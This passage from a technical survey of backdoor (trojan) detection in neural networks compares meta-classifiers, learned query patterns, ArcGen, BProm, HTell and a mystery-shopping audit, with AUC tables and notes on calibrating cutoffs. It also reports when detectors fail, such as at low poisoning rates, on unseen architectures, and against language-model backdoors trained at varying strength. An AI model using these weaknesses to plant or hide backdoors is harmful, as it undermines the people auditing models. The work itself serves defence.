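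Ten triggers appeared in the training networks and the other ten in the test networks. For GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet, the source and target classes of the test backdoors were also new, so the detector could not succeed by memorising class pairs. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests lacked this second safeguard, which may have made them easier.

The table shows the AUC for different numbers of learned patterns and for ten pictures of random noise.

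| Data and network design | Ten noise pictures | One pattern | Five patterns | Ten patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, VGG-like | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-like | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| GTSRB, VGG-like | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-like | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-like | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Noise was of little use except on MNIST, which confirms that the queries need tuning. Five patterns worked almost as well as ten.

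Kolouri and colleagues suggest that each pattern becomes a collection of many triggers during training. A network that has learned some trigger as a key feature of a class is then likely to respond to the pattern. If so, the patterns should work best for triggers that resemble those in the training networks.

The tests with different trigger sizes fit this explanation. Patterns trained on networks with 7-by-7-pixel triggers had an AUC of 0.83 on networks with 5-by-5-pixel triggers, and 0.80 when the sizes were swapped. MNTD did better on unfamiliar shapes, perhaps because its shadow models had triggers of many sizes.

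Kolouri and colleagues also tested a simplified variant of Neural Cleanse, labeled "Neural-Cleanse", which had AUCs of 0.94 on MNIST, 0.59 on CIFAR-10 and 0.74 on GTSRB. The variant received the trigger's size in advance, did not penalize trigger size, and scored each model by its most effective trigger across all pairs of classes. It didn't compute trigger norms or an anomaly index, so these AUCs are weak evidence of how well the original scanner works. The variant took about 30 minutes per GTSRB model, compared with 20 milliseconds for the learned patterns.

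### Network designs the detector has not seen

*ArcGen* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested MNTD and Universal Litmus Patterns on GTSRB models and found that both transferred poorly. Their AUCs were 0.92 to 0.98 on a simple network design used in training, but only 0.47 to 0.54, no better than chance, on MobileNetV2, which was not used in training.

This contrasts sharply with the AUC of 0.88 that Xu and colleagues report for an unseen MobileNet. Their detector was trained on five large architectures and inspected only two-class models, which may have made the transfer easier. Their sample was also small, but chance alone can't explain an effect this large.

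Yang and colleagues found that different network designs give differently distributed outputs for the same queries. A boundary that separates clean from trojaned models of one design can therefore misclassify models of another. The same problem arises when a defender sets a threshold for trigger norms using reference models of the wrong design.

The ArcGen detector passes a model's outputs through extra layers that learn to remove differences between architectures. Another network is trained to predict the model's architecture from the processed outputs, and the extra layers are trained to make those predictions wrong. The defender also plants the same backdoor in models with several architectures, and training makes their processed outputs more similar. ArcGen randomly sets some of the shadow models' weights to zero to imitate more architectures.

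ArcGen improved detection on unseen designs by up to 42.5% in tests involving 16,896 models, but it needs much more data than MNTD. The defender had 45% of the training set and, for most datasets, trained 512 shadow models for each of three designs. The objection that the defender could use a clean model instead applies again with that much data.

### Detectors that need fewer shadow models

*Prompting the Unseen* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) needs only about 20 shadow models because it first gives each model a task that should be harder for a trojaned one.

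Their detector, BProm, takes pictures from an unrelated dataset, shrinks them and surrounds them with a border of adjustable noise. It then tunes the border, leaving the model's parameters unchanged, so that the model sorts the pictures into their own classes. The researchers expect this to work less well on a backdoored model, because the target class lies next to every other class and the model's classes no longer line up with those of the new data. Accuracy on the new task was 33% for CIFAR-10 models with one target class and 23% for those with three.

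BProm uses a random forest, a collection of decision trees, instead of a cutoff on this accuracy. It joins a model's outputs for a sample of the new pictures into a vector and trains the forest on vectors from ten clean and ten trojaned shadow models. The shadow models need about as much clean data as in MNTD, 1,000 pictures for CIFAR-10.

The AUC averaged 1.000 on CIFAR-10 and 0.983 on GTSRB across eight attacks, even though all the trojaned shadow models had the same type of backdoor. For a blended trigger on CIFAR-10, the AUC rose from 0.67 with 2 shadow models to 0.87 with 10 and 1.00 with 20.

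BProm was less reliable when the attacker poisoned less of the data. With a blended trigger on CIFAR-10, its AUC was 0.93 when 10% of the training pictures were poisoned but only 0.61 at 5%, although the trigger still worked 99.6% of the time at 5%. The type of trigger also matters, since BProm perfectly separated models with a patch trigger from clean ones even when only 0.2% of the pictures were poisoned. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that BProm struggles with all-to-all attacks, which MNTD detected well.

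Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in detectors for language models. The success of both trigger inversion and meta-classifiers depended heavily on how intensely the attacker had trained the model on poisoned data. A defender who makes shadow models should therefore vary the strength of the backdoors as well as the triggers.

Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, use trojaned examples only to set the threshold. They imagine a consumer protection authority that orders a model from a training service to check whether the service adds backdoors. The backdoors are semantic, meaning they respond to a certain kind of natural picture unrelated to the task, so there is no small pattern to invert.

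The authority chooses the data and knows the training recipe, so it can train its own pool of fewer than 30 models, half of them trojaned. A suspect's score is its median distance from the clean models in the pool, meaning how differently it and they respond to the same inputs. The authority then picks the cutoff that maximises Youden's J on the pool. In the best version, the authority asks the service to use adversarial training and compares the models on inputs reconstructed from the models themselves. This version often separated clean from trojaned models completely.

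The pool can be small because the distance measure is fixed in advance and the examples are needed only to set the cutoff. Berta and colleagues contrast this with detectors such as Universal Litmus Patterns, which need more than 1,000 models. But a buyer of a finished model rarely knows exactly how it was trained. Fourteen clean models are also too few for a strict guarantee, since by the rank rule even a cutoff at the highest clean score allows an average false-positive rate of 6.7%.

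### Random probes without shadow models

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, avoid both shadow models and learned queries. Their detector, HTell, feeds random numbers directly into a network's head, the last part, which turns features into class scores. In the simplest case, the score for class i is

zᵢ = wᵢ·h + bᵢ

where h is the list of features and wᵢ and bᵢ are the class's weights and bias. A trigger adds something to h, and the target class's score must then exceed all the others. Training can achieve this by enlarging the target's weights or raising its bias, among other changes. These changes tend to enlarge the region of feature space that belongs to the target class, so an unusual share of random probes land there or produce a high score for that class.

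HTell detected 99.03% of more than 6,000 trojaned models and wrongly flagged 2.11% of more than 700 clean ones, taking an average of 12.7 milliseconds per model. The test covered 14 network designs and 21 types of attack. It included many more clean models than most of the other studies, so its false-positive rate is fairly precise for models of these kinds.

This differs from the poor results for random queries in the experiments by Kolouri and colleagues, perhaps because they fed noise pictures through the whole network. The earlier layers may turn the noise into features that reveal little about the head. HTell skips those layers by inserting values in the middle of the network, which a customer of an online service can't do, whereas MNTD and BProm only need to send pictures and read the results.

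### The meta-classifier still needs a cutoff

A trained detector learns its own boundary, but that boundary reflects the mix of models in its training set. MNTD learns from equal numbers of clean and trojaned models. If its score is a well-calibrated probability s for that mix, the odds for a suspect from a collection with a share π of trojaned models are

s/(1 − s) × π/(1 − π)

If half the models are trojaned, a score of 0.5 means a 50% chance that a model has a backdoor. If one in 100 is trojaned, the same score means a 1% chance, and the score has to exceed 0.99 before a backdoor is more likely than not.

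The scores may also shift between the shadow models and the suspects, and the AUC would not measure that shift. A cutoff chosen on the weak CIFAR-10 shadow models could flag too many or too few of the more accurate clean suspects.

A defender could apply the rank rule to clean shadow models that were not used to train the detector. MNTD already sets aside 256 for validation, enough for an average false-positive rate of 1% if clean suspects tend to score no higher than clean shadow models. CBD presents evidence that this condition holds for its own score, but the MNTD experiments did not test whether it holds for MNTD's.

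Small test sets add to the uncertainty. Huang and colleagues tested BProm on 30 clean models, so even a cutoff that flagged none of them could have an actual false-positive rate of up to 9.5%.
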